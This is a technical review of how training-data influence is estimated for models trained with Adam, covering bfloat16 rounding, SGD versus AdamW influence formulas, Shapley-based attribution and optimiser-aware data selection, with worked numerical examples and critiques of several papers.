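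Many training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for updates but round it to bfloat16 to compute the model's outputs. This works in a long run because small updates build up in the 32-bit copy until they cross a rounding boundary. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 updates in the same direction to cross one. They found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same after each step, although about 99% of the gradients were nonzero.

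The 32-bit copy is not enough in a one-step experiment because there are no later steps in which updates can build up. The researcher should also compute the outputs in 32-bit precision. This matters most for a model downloaded in bfloat16, because every weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value and small updates cannot push it over a rounding boundary. Rounding also keeps only the largest updates, which distorts the comparison between items and weakens the overall effect.

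The training loss may not show that rounding is erasing weight updates. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, trained robot-control models with AdamW and stored their weights either in bfloat16 alone or in 32-bit precision. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, rounding erased at least 96% of the updates in runs that kept all trainable weights in bfloat16. For another model at a low learning rate, storing most weights in bfloat16 cut the success rate from 80.9% to 5.1%, even though the loss still fell. To check for this problem in a one-step experiment, a researcher can print the number format of each trainable parameter before the step and count how many parameters with non-zero gradients have changed after it.

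## Checks against retraining: SGD formulas applied to models trained with Adam

SGD formulas can give misleading estimates of how an example affected a training run that used Adam. Deng and colleagues removed single examples from AdamW runs, measured the real effects, and compared them with two predictions, one derived for SGD and one for AdamW. The AdamW formula ranked the examples more accurately in every setting. When they trained with SGD instead, the SGD formula always ranked them more accurately.

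### Leaving out an example and replaying the run

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why retraining a neural network without one example is a poor way to measure that example's effect. Removing one example usually changes the model less than a new random initialisation or data order does, so noise hides the effect. In the paper's experiments, every prediction method scored much worse when predicting the effect of removing a single example than when predicting the effect of removing a large group.

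Deng and colleagues avoid most of this noise with their replay test, which leaves the example out of one update and repeats the later steps with the same batches. If the final test loss is higher than in the original run, the example helped. The test removes only one use of the example, so if the run passes over the data several times, as their GPT-2 runs did, the model still trains on it in the other passes.

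Replaying a run for every example would take far too long, which is why researchers want a formula. The one for SGD, called SGD-influence, starts from the fact that leaving out item k shifts the parameters by ηgₖ. It then follows this shift through the later steps. The predicted change in the test loss f is

η ∇f · M gₖ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the test loss at the end of the run, and M is the product of the matrices I − ηH, one for each later step, where H is the Hessian (the curvature) of the training loss at that step. In a direction with curvature 5, at a learning rate η of 0.01, each step shrinks the shift by 5%, so about 8% of it is left after 50 steps. If the item occurred in the last step, there are no later steps, so M is the identity and the formula reduces to the one-step inner product.

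Deng and colleagues sort the errors of such predictions into three types:

- Config-level errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one. Batch order and learning rates are easy to copy from the training log, so the main error of this type is optimiser mismatch.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations in the formula, mainly the assumption that the effects of a removal are linear.
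- System-level errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that do not always give identical results. These also affect the replayed run, and they were small.

### Following a removal through AdamW

Under AdamW, an item's gradient stays in both moments, so shifting the parameters by the item's contribution is not equivalent to removing it. AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, therefore replaces the batch gradient G with G − s gₖ, where s = 0 is the original run and s = 1 is full removal. It then calculates how fast the parameters and both moments change with s at s = 0.

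At the step itself, the first moment changes by −(1 − β₁)gₖ and the second by −2(1 − β₂)Ggₖ, and both changes alter the update. From then on, the method tracks the shifts in each parameter and in its first and second moments. The shifts in the parameters change the next gradient through the curvature, that gradient changes the moments, and the moments change the next update.

An example with one parameter shows why both moments matter. Suppose the parameter's gradient has long been 1 and stays at 1, Adam uses its default settings, and we remove an item that supplies a tenth of one batch gradient. The table gives the total change in how far the parameter has moved, as a percentage of the learning rate η, if curvature is ignored.

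| Steps counted | Through the first moment | Through the second moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| 10 | −6.5 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| 100 | −10.0 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| 1,000 | −10.0 | +6.3 | −3.7 |
| 5,000 | −10.0 | +9.9 | −0.1 |

Removing the item weakens the momentum, which shortens the next few steps. It also lowers the denominator slightly, which lengthens thousands of later steps, and the two effects eventually cancel. With β₂ = 0.95, as in some of the tests below, most of the cancellation takes about 60 steps. This example is extreme because the gradient never changes. When gradients often change sign, the effect through the denominator is much smaller.

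The calculation also shows where AdamW-influence should work worst. At a fresh first step, its formula for the immediate effect becomes the near-zero derivative derived earlier, so it gives almost every item an immediate effect of nearly zero. The real effect comes from sign flips, which a derivative cannot detect. (The formula for this step in the paper's appendix leaves out the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, but the algorithm that follows it includes them.)

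The replay tests give little information about one-step experiments with a fresh optimiser. In the image experiments, Deng and colleagues tested 200 randomly chosen examples from runs of 78 steps, so only two or three would be expected to come from the first step. They also measured the effect of those first-step examples at the end of the run, after 77 further updates.

### How well the two formulas rank examples

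Deng and colleagues trained four models with AdamW. They trained a small fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN) on the MNIST handwritten digits, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) on instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real effects, averaged over several hundred test items. A correlation of 1 means the formula puts the examples in exactly the right order.

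| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser roughly doubles the correlation for the language models but makes little difference for the MLP at 10⁻⁵. At the highest learning rates, neither formula predicts well, so matching the optimiser is not enough to make a prediction reliable.

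SGD-influence did better on models trained with SGD, so AdamW-influence is not the better method for every optimiser. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 on the MLP and 0.808 on the CNN, while AdamW-influence scored below 0.05 on both.

The runs lasted only 48 to 96 steps, and their length strongly affected the results. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the amount of text for GPT-2, and with it the number of steps, cut the correlation of AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327 and that of SGD-influence from 0.321 to 0.158. Pretraining can take more than 100,000 steps, which is too far to extrapolate from these results.

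The Llama test has other limits. Its run had 64 steps but a warm-up of 100, so the learning rate was still rising when training ended. AdamW-influence also needs about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence, and tracking every parameter of a language model would take too much of both. Methods for SGD often compress gradients by mixing parameters at random, but this does not work for Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues instead tracked ten random sets of 256 parameters and averaged the scores, so the Llama predictions depend on at most 2,560 of about a billion parameters. This sampling may cause some of the remaining error on Llama.

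### Why mismatch dominates at low learning rates and late in training

For the MLP, Deng and colleagues also measured how much of SGD-influence's error comes from optimiser mismatch, by subtracting the error of AdamW-influence from that of SGD-influence. Mismatch made up a larger share of the error at lower learning rates and for examples used near the end of training.

The reason is that the other main error shrinks much faster. AdamW-influence treats effects as linear, which they are not, so each later step adds a small error. Deng and colleagues derive an estimate in which this error is proportional to the learning rate times the square of the parameter shift. The shift is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate tenfold should therefore cut the error at each step about a thousandfold, while the real effect of the example falls only tenfold.

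SGD-influence leaves out Adam's division by √v̂, and unlike the nonlinearity error, the resulting mismatch error is as large relative to the real effect at a low learning rate as at a high one. Suppose that an example's real effect is 100 units, and that mismatch and nonlinearity each cause an error of 40. At a tenth of the learning rate, the effect is 10, the mismatch error is 4 and the nonlinearity error is 0.04, so mismatch's share of the error rises from half to 99%.

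When an example is used near the end of training, nonlinearity errors have few later steps in which to build up. AdamW-influence ranked such examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. The SGD formula lacks the division by √v̂ even when only one step is left.

Part of the mismatch error at low learning rates may be a uniform error of scale, which the error shares include but rank correlations ignore. This could be why these results seem to conflict with the correlations for the MLP, where matching the optimiser helped least, in relative terms, at 10⁻⁵. For example, if √v̂ is 0.01 for every parameter, SGD-influence underestimates every effect by a factor of 100 but still ranks the examples correctly. Such an error matters for measuring how much an example changed the loss, but not for finding the most influential examples.

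### What happens over longer training

Bae and colleagues had included the optimiser in an influence formula two years earlier. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients, the curvature and Adam's denominator as constant within each. Freezing the denominator in this way leaves out an example's effect on the second moment. The approximation lets SOURCE use only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments) instead of a record of every step.

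The formula also shows how the choice of optimiser matters less over time in a simple case. Take a single parameter with curvature h, and let p be the number by which the optimiser multiplies its gradient: 1 for SGD, and 1/(√v̂ + ε) for Adam. After K steps on a dataset of N examples, removing an example with gradient g shifts the parameter by about

(g/N) × (1 − exp(−ηKph)) / h

For short training this is close to ηKpg/N, which is proportional to p. For long training it approaches g/(Nh), which doesn't depend on p. Suppose two parameters have the same curvature and g, but p is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. If ηKh is 0.01, the second parameter shifts 9.6 times as far as the first. If ηKh is 1, it shifts 1.6 times as far, and if ηKh is 10, the two shifts are practically equal.

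If training has a single best solution and reaches it, the optimiser affects how training gets there but not the final model. Real networks have many solutions, and training of large language models usually stops well before reaching one, so the optimiser also affects the final model. In a one-step experiment, the opposite extreme from training to convergence, the multiplier p has its full effect.

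To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues trained models several times on each of 100 random halves of each dataset, then checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted the results. Among the methods they compared on single models, SOURCE did best on every task, including BERT and GPT-2 trained with AdamW. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from accounting for the optimiser, because SOURCE also differs from the other methods in other ways.

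One of their results suggests that the other differences matter a lot. On a dataset of clothing images, where they trained with SGD with momentum, SOURCE scored 0.46 and TracIn 0.20. TracIn assumes SGD, so its assumption about the optimiser was roughly right here. But unlike SOURCE, it adds up inner products without following each update's effect through later training.

### The Shapley value within one run

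Another group of methods divides the credit for a whole batch instead of predicting the effect of one removal. They use the Shapley value, which averages an item's effect over all subsets of the batch, so the credits add up to the total change. Two items that always have the same effect get the same credit, and an item that never changes anything gets none.

Researchers originally calculated Shapley values for training data by retraining the model on many subsets. Wang and colleagues replaced this with In-Run Data Shapley, which adds up the values calculated at each step of a single run. Under SGD, an item's first-order Shapley value for a step is its usual contribution, −η ∇f · gₖ.

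These inner products take little compute because, in a simple layer, each one factors into two much smaller inner products, as the coupling kernel did in the last layer. The method doesn't need to store a full gradient for each item, and its fastest form adds almost no training time.

Wang and colleagues applied it to the pretraining of GPT-2. They found that a training text contributed to the model's performance on a complete rewrite of that text, and that general text mattered most early in training. They used SGD scores to approximate scores for Adam, so these findings also depend on how good that approximation is.

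Ding and colleagues adapted the method to Adam. They give four correlations as evidence that an SGD stand-in is not good enough, but the four numbers measure different things:

| Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | Shapley values from retraining with SGD, and from retraining with Adam |
| 0.11 | In the abstract: SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam. In the main text: scores from separate SGD and Adam runs |
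| 0.74 | SGD-based scores and true effects under Adam, according to the introduction. The results section gives 0.84 |
| Above 0.99 | Adam-based scores and the effects of real one-step Adam updates |

The 0.058, rounded to 0.06 at the start, is the correlation between the retraining results for SGD and Adam. It does not measure the accuracy of any formula, and noise could account for much of the disagreement between the optimisers. If SGD values from two random seeds had a correlation of only 0.1, and the same were true for Adam, a real correlation of 0.6 between the optimisers would appear as 0.06.

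The two descriptions of the 0.11 contradict each other. According to the main text, it compares two sets of scores and involves no true effects, so it is weak evidence that SGD formulas fail to predict what happens under Adam.

The 0.84 is the most relevant number for one-step experiments because the true effects come from explicit Adam steps within a single run. SGD-based scores predicted these effects fairly well. Across learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, the Adam-based scores stayed above 0.96, while the SGD-based scores were lower and less stable. Ding and colleagues do not name the model used in any of the four comparisons, or say at which steps they took the measurements for the 0.84. Their other experiments used models with at most 124 million parameters.

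### Does the Adam version give each example its own score?

The main theorem of Ding and colleagues does not. It gives the score of example z at step t as

−ηₜ ∇f · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

This expression does not contain z, so if mₜ and vₜ are the optimiser's moments, every example in the batch gets the same score, which is the effect of the whole step. The proof equates this score with the change from adding z to any subset of the batch, which cannot be true for every example at once.

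The appendix contains a version that works better. It freezes the denominator at its value from the previous step and splits the score into two terms. One comes from the old momentum and is the same for every example in the batch. The other comes from the example's own gradient, with each parameter's entry divided by that parameter's √v̂. Ding and colleagues must have used something like this version in their tests, because identical scores could not have ranked the examples.

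Even these scores are not Shapley values, because they do not add up to the effect of the step. In the earlier three-item example with accumulated moments, the full Adam step changes the output by −0.0050, of which −0.0027 comes from past batches.

| Item | Main theorem | Appendix version | Own gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0050 | −0.0043 | −0.0016 |
| B | −0.0050 | −0.0029 | −0.0002 |
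| C | −0.0050 | −0.0032 | −0.0005 |
| Past batches | counted in each item | counted in each item | −0.0027 |
| Sum | −0.0150 | −0.0104 | −0.0050 |

The appendix version counts the momentum three times, once for each example. Using only the term from the example's own gradient avoids this. If the denominator is frozen, that term is also the example's Shapley value, because it does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

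The extra momentum term does not change the ranking of examples within a batch, but it can change the ranking over a whole run, because each example accumulates the momentum terms of the steps in which it appears. The term could also have raised the correlation of above 0.99. If the test pooled examples from different steps, the predicted and real effects would both contain the same momentum term, which would raise their correlation even if the parts specific to each example did not match.

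The formula has a different problem at a fresh first step. The earlier second moment is zero there, so the frozen denominator is ε, and the score becomes −η ∇f · gₖ / ε. This is the SGD score multiplied by a constant, so the Adam version would rank the examples exactly as SGD does. The ranking would not reflect the real Adam step, which depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient entries.

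Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores can find the source of a text. They trained DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, chose a training passage, and had another language model write variations on it. They then ranked about 1,000 training passages by their influence on each variation. The table gives the average rank of the original passage, where 1 is best, and includes BM25, a standard keyword search method.

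| Variation | Adam version | SGD version | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 3.4 | 166.4 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 6.6 | 150.0 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 96.6 | 192.6 | 169.8 |
| Same topic | 69.4 | 233.0 | 328.4 |

The Adam version does much better than the SGD version. One possible reason is that passages with large gradients dominate the SGD scores more than the Adam scores. But the test assumes that the original passage influenced the model most. This is plausible for a near copy of the passage, but other passages may have mattered more for a text that only shares its topic. Only removing passages and training again could show which ones mattered most.

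When Ding and colleagues trained GPT-2, the Adam version slowed training by about 5% and used almost no extra memory. A direct calculation, with a separate Adam update for each example, ran at little more than a quarter of the normal speed. Adam scores take about as long to compute as SGD scores, so speed is not a strong reason to use SGD formulas on an Adam run. However, Adam scores require the optimiser's second moments, which developers often do not publish.

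### A pretraining study that still assumes SGD

Some researchers still use SGD formulas for models trained with Adam because the exact calculation is complicated. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 training configurations from the Pythia and PolyPythias collections, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. These models are far larger than those in the replay tests, but the study did not retrain any of them with data removed.

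Nishida and colleagues measure how much an update reduces the squared distance between the current parameters and the final ones. If a parameter is 10 away from its final value and an update moves it 1 closer, the squared distance falls from 100 to 81, so the update contributes 19. For a whole batch, this measure is exact under any optimiser, because it uses only the parameters before and after the step and the final parameters.

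To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, they assume that each example moved the parameters by −ηgₖ, as under SGD, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Under Adam, these movements do not add up to the real update and give too much weight to parameters that usually have large gradients.

By this method's estimate, literature was among the most helpful data early in training, and science and computing texts became more helpful later. The pattern was similar across model sizes and random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But all the models share the same mismatch, so their agreement does not show that the pattern would remain after correcting for Adam.

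Their accuracy check measures only the error from using few checkpoints, so it does not test the assumption either. For a 70-million-parameter model, they retrained three stretches of the run, saved every step, and compared the "exact" contributions with the estimates from widely spaced checkpoints. The correlation rose from 0.62 early in training to 0.95 late. But the "exact" contributions also use the SGD rule to divide each batch.

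A partial correction would take fairly little compute. At a few checkpoints, a researcher could rebuild approximate second moments with the zero-learning-rate method, divide each example's gradient by √v̂ + ε, and repeat the ranking. If literature still ranked first at early checkpoints and science at later ones, the finding would no longer depend on giving every parameter the same weight.

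## Evidence from choosing training data by estimated influence

If influence scores are accurate, training on only the highest-scoring examples should produce a better model, so selecting data this way tests the scores indirectly. If a scoring rule erases the differences between examples, the selection is almost random, and the resulting model should be little better than one trained on random examples. The test also suits large models because it does not require a separate training run for each example.

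In these experiments, scores based only on gradient signs work worse than scores that also use the sizes of the gradient's entries. There is weaker evidence on whether the scoring rule has to match the optimiser used in training.

### Gradient size and answer length

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selected data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions using example answers. The goal was to find the 5% of about 270,000 examples that would help most with a target task, given only a few sample questions from that task. *LESS* first trained the model on a random 5% of the examples for four passes, and saved the model and Adam's moments after each pass. One pass takes about 105 steps, so Adam's moments already reflect a long history of gradients at the first checkpoint.

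At each checkpoint i, they combined the moments with the gradient of example z to get Γᵢ(z), the direction of an Adam step on that example alone. The example's score is

Σ ηᵢ cos(∇fᵢ, Γᵢ(z))

where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the sample questions and ηᵢ is the average learning rate during that pass.

They used a cosine instead of an inner product because inner products favour short answers. The loss for an answer is an average over its tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so longer answers have smaller gradients. If the token gradients were unrelated and equal in size, the average over 100 tokens would be a tenth as large as one token's gradient. The examples they picked using inner products had average lengths of 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 for random examples. Training on them gave an average score of 45.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for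 random examples and 49.3 for examples picked using cosines.

If gradient size mostly reflects answer length, that is an argument against choosing SGD to preserve it. Discarding size could improve the measurement, and one step on a single example with a newly initialised Adam discards it automatically.

But the effect of gradient size is an artefact only for some research questions. When training averages the loss over each answer, a short answer changes the model more in one step, and a one-step measurement should show this. Xia and colleagues do not blame the influence formula for the problem either. The direction of the bias also depends on how the researcher defines the loss. Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it would tend to favour long answers, and *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) describes earlier work in which uncorrected scores favoured long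 texts.

A researcher using SGD can correct for length openly afterwards, for example by comparing only answers of similar length, but doesn't have that choice after a single step with a newly initialised Adam optimiser.

### Signs, raw gradients and Adam directions

In a separate comparison, Xia and colleagues replaced Γ with either the raw gradient, as under SGD, or the gradient's sign, which gives the direction of Adam's first step. They used each rule to select 5% of the data, then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the selected data. The benchmarks cover exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension in several languages (TydiQA) and reasoning puzzles (BBH).

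| Benchmark | Random | Sign | SGD | Adam, accumulated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

Sign scores achieved 40% of the improvement over random selection that Adam scores did, and SGD scores achieved 82%. In other runs with this model, the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.4 to 0.7 points. SGD scores beat sign scores by more than this on all three benchmarks, but the difference between SGD and Adam scores is less certain.

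The SGD scores were probably cosines too, since scores without this correction did no better than chance in the length test. If so, all three rules ignore the gradient's overall size, and signs did worse because they also erase the differences in size between its entries.

SGD worked better here for estimating influence than for training. When Xia and colleagues trained on a random quarter of the data, the model's average score was 44.0 with SGD and 46.9 with Adam.

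Their Adam score has a weakness of its own. Γ contains the old momentum, which does not affect a ranking by inner products at one checkpoint, but in a cosine it pulls all the directions together. In the earlier three-item example with accumulated moments, the cosines are:

| Item | With old momentum | Own gradient only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The momentum hides almost all of the difference between A and B. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a newer selection method, leaves out momentum and keeps only the division by √v, where v can come from a warm-up run.

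For a downloaded model without published moments, Xia and colleagues had to use SGD scores and skip the warm-up. The average was 46.2, about the same as random selection. The missing moments are probably not the main reason for the low average, because SGD scores gave 49.7 after a full warm-up. Whether the weights have started to adapt to the kind of data under study seems to matter more.

### Selecting texts at every pretraining step

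Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, select data throughout pretraining. At each step, their method scores a pool of candidate texts, chooses some of them, and trains on those. The score of candidate k is

η (Pgₖ) · ∇f − η² (Pgₖ) · S

P stands for the optimiser's effect on a gradient. Under SGD it leaves the gradient unchanged, and under AdamW it divides each entry by a frozen √v̂, apart from a constant. S is the sum of Pg over the texts already chosen for this step, so the second term lowers the score of a text that would repeat their effect. The method then samples texts at random, favouring those with higher scores.

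They tested this with AdamW and Muon. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradient and approximately orthogonalises it, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison given equal data, but that AdamW was still ahead on language models given equal training time.

The next table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks after training on 30 billion tokens of web text. GREATS is an earlier method that scores texts by their raw gradients. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion.

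| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 41.43 |
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 41.75 |

OPUS leads in every row, but its lead over random selection on GPT-2 XL depends heavily on one benchmark, a two-option pronoun test. OPUS scored 48% on it and random selection 37%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Without this benchmark, the lead over random selection shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, although the lead over GREATS is still 1.7. The AdamW result is more convincing because the improvement extends to most of the benchmarks.

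The comparison of OPUS with GREATS doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser term, because OPUS also computes ∇f from different reference texts and samples examples at random, while GREATS typically takes the highest-scoring ones.

### The gain from selection and the spread of scores

Fan and colleagues changed the scoring rule while keeping the rest of the method the same. At each step they draw twice as many texts as they need and keep half, favouring high scores. If the scores are Gaussian and equal the texts' true first-order effects, keeping the top half gives an extra fall in loss, compared with random selection, of

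0.798 × (standard deviation of the scores)

The constant is the average of the upper half of a standard Gaussian. If the scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a random batch lowers the loss by 10 units and a selected batch lowers it by about 14. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the selected batch would lower the loss by only 0.4 units more than the random one. Keeping the top quarter instead of the top half raises the constant from 0.80 to 1.27 but requires scoring twice as many texts to fill the same batch. The gain per text scored is highest when half are kept.

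The assumption that scores equal true effects is crucial, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the spread 100 times larger but leaves the top half unchanged. If the scores have only a correlation r with the true effects, and both are Gaussian, the gain is 0.798 × r × the standard deviation of the true effects. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that selection needs a correct ranking as well as spread. Their proof that AdamW scores have more spread than SGD scores assumes that the relevant second moments are small, and dividing by small numbers makes any score larger. The proof is therefore weak evidence that AdamW ranks texts better.

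One of their experiments shows the difference between spread and accuracy. They normally recompute the reference gradient ∇f every 1,000 steps. When they recomputed it only every 10,000 steps, the selection became more decisive, but the loss on the target questions rose from 3.718 to 3.824.

### Sign collapse

Fan and colleagues also prove that scores can lose nearly all their spread under Lion, an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction

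sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

where m is the momentum. If m is 1 for some parameter, a text changes the direction only if its gradient there is below −9. If the texts' gradients have mean zero and standard deviation 3, this happens for about one text in 700. All the others contribute exactly the same amount through that parameter. Fan and colleagues call this sign collapse. The masked first step with Adam loses information in a similar way, except that there the rest of the batch fixes the sign, and here the momentum does.

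For the general result, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the texts' gradients for a parameter, and suppose that 9|m| is at least κ(σ + |μ|) for every relevant parameter. The variance of the Lion scores is then at most

8 exp(−κ²/2) η² |∇f|²

The bound is the largest variance that sign scores could have, multiplied by 8 and by the exponential factor. It equals 9% of that maximum at κ = 3 and 0.3% at κ = 4.

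This applies only when momentum is very dominant. If m is close to the mean gradient μ, κ reaches 3 only when the mean is at least half the standard deviation, and the gradients of single texts are usually noisier than that. When the mean is an eighth of the standard deviation, κ is 1 and the bound exceeds the maximum, so it guarantees nothing. The scores could still lose information about size in that case, but the proof doesn't show that they collapse.

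The training runs did not use this exact score. Fan and colleagues replaced it with a linearised form that multiplies each entry of a text's gradient by the sign of the momentum:

η Σ sign(mᵢ) gₖᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the reference gradient at parameter i. This form keeps the size of the gradient and has exactly the same spread as the SGD score, so sign collapse can't explain how Lion performed in the runs.

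A problem with the ranking could explain it. Suppose ∇f is (1, 1), the momentum has signs (+, −), and a text has gradient (0, 2). An SGD step on the text would lower the loss, and the text's gradient can only push Lion's step in the same helpful direction. But its linearised score is −2, which marks it as harmful. If positive and negative momentum signs carry equal weight in the scores, the linearised scores are uncorrelated with the SGD scores under the Gaussian model, so selecting texts by them should do about as well as chance.

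### Results for five optimisers

Fan and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, each with and without selection. They tested AdamW, Lion, a variant of Muon, AdEMAMix (which adds a slower momentum to Adam) and Sophia (which divides by an estimate of curvature). The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on the correct answers to five sets of questions. Questions from the same five sets guided the selection.

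| Optimiser | Gain at 124M | Gain at 720M |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

The two optimisers that divide by Adam's second moment gained the most, and Lion gained almost nothing. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the small differences may be noise. The gap between AdamW and Lion, however, is large at both sizes.

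The table does not account for the extra text that selection processes. A run with selection scores twice as much text as it trains on. When Fan and colleagues gave standard training that larger amount of text, it did better than selection with all five optimisers.

### AdamW scores when Muon does the training

Fan and colleagues also chose the optimiser that defined the scores separately from the one used for training. With AdamW training, AdamW scores worked best, and selecting data by Lion or Sophia scores was hardly better than no selection. With Muon training, AdamW scores again worked best, and even raw gradients did better than Muon's own scores.

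This weakens Wang, Ouyang and colleagues' explanation for their results, that scores should match the optimiser that trains the model. Their Muon scores beat the raw-gradient method, but the two methods also used different reference texts and sampling. When Fan and colleagues changed only the scores, raw-gradient scores beat Muon scores. The two groups also approximate Muon differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

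Muon can hide a text's contribution much as sign descent does. Suppose the momentum of a small weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Exact orthogonalisation turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a text changes the 3 to a 4, the result is the same, so the text has no effect on the step. Fan and colleagues prove that this holds for any change that strengthens or weakens the existing directions without rotating the update. A masked one-step experiment with Muon would therefore miss such contributions even with accumulated momentum, apart from any effect of errors in Muon's approximate orthogonalisation. The scores in their runs came from a simpler formula that keeps this information, so the proof does not explain Muon's results.

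The success of AdamW scores is consistent with the finding that Adam's first step discards gradient size, because these scores use an accumulated √v̂ that stays fixed during scoring. A text with twice the gradient therefore still gets twice the first-order score. The selection results support Adam with an accumulated state as an alternative to SGD, and the weak sign scores in the Llama 2 comparison are evidence against a freshly initialised Adam.

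### Why a useful score may not be accurate

Selection only requires a rough ranking. If scores and true effects are both Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, a third of the texts end up in the wrong half, but selection still achieves half of the greatest possible gain. These scores would be far too inaccurate to measure how much one example changed one output.

Scores can be useful even when they come from a different model. Xia and colleagues used scores from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to select data for the 13-billion-parameter version. On TydiQA, the larger model reached 57.5 with this data and 54.6 with data chosen by its own scores. The smaller model's gradients cannot measure influence on the larger model more accurately than the larger model's own gradients do, so they may instead have favoured generally helpful kinds of example, such as questions that require the same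 sort of reasoning.

Accurate scores can also lead to poor selections. Two copies of an excellent example will both correctly score high for a single step, but the second adds little once the model has learned from the first. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the penalty term in OPUS only covers repetition within one step. An example can also help at the step where it is used without improving the finished model.

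Researchers could test the scores' accuracy during the same training runs. At a few checkpoints, they could save the weights and moments, take the real optimiser step with and without one of the selected texts, and compare the difference in loss with that text's score. Repeating this for a few hundred texts would show whether AdamW scores work well because they predict the effects of training or for some other reason.
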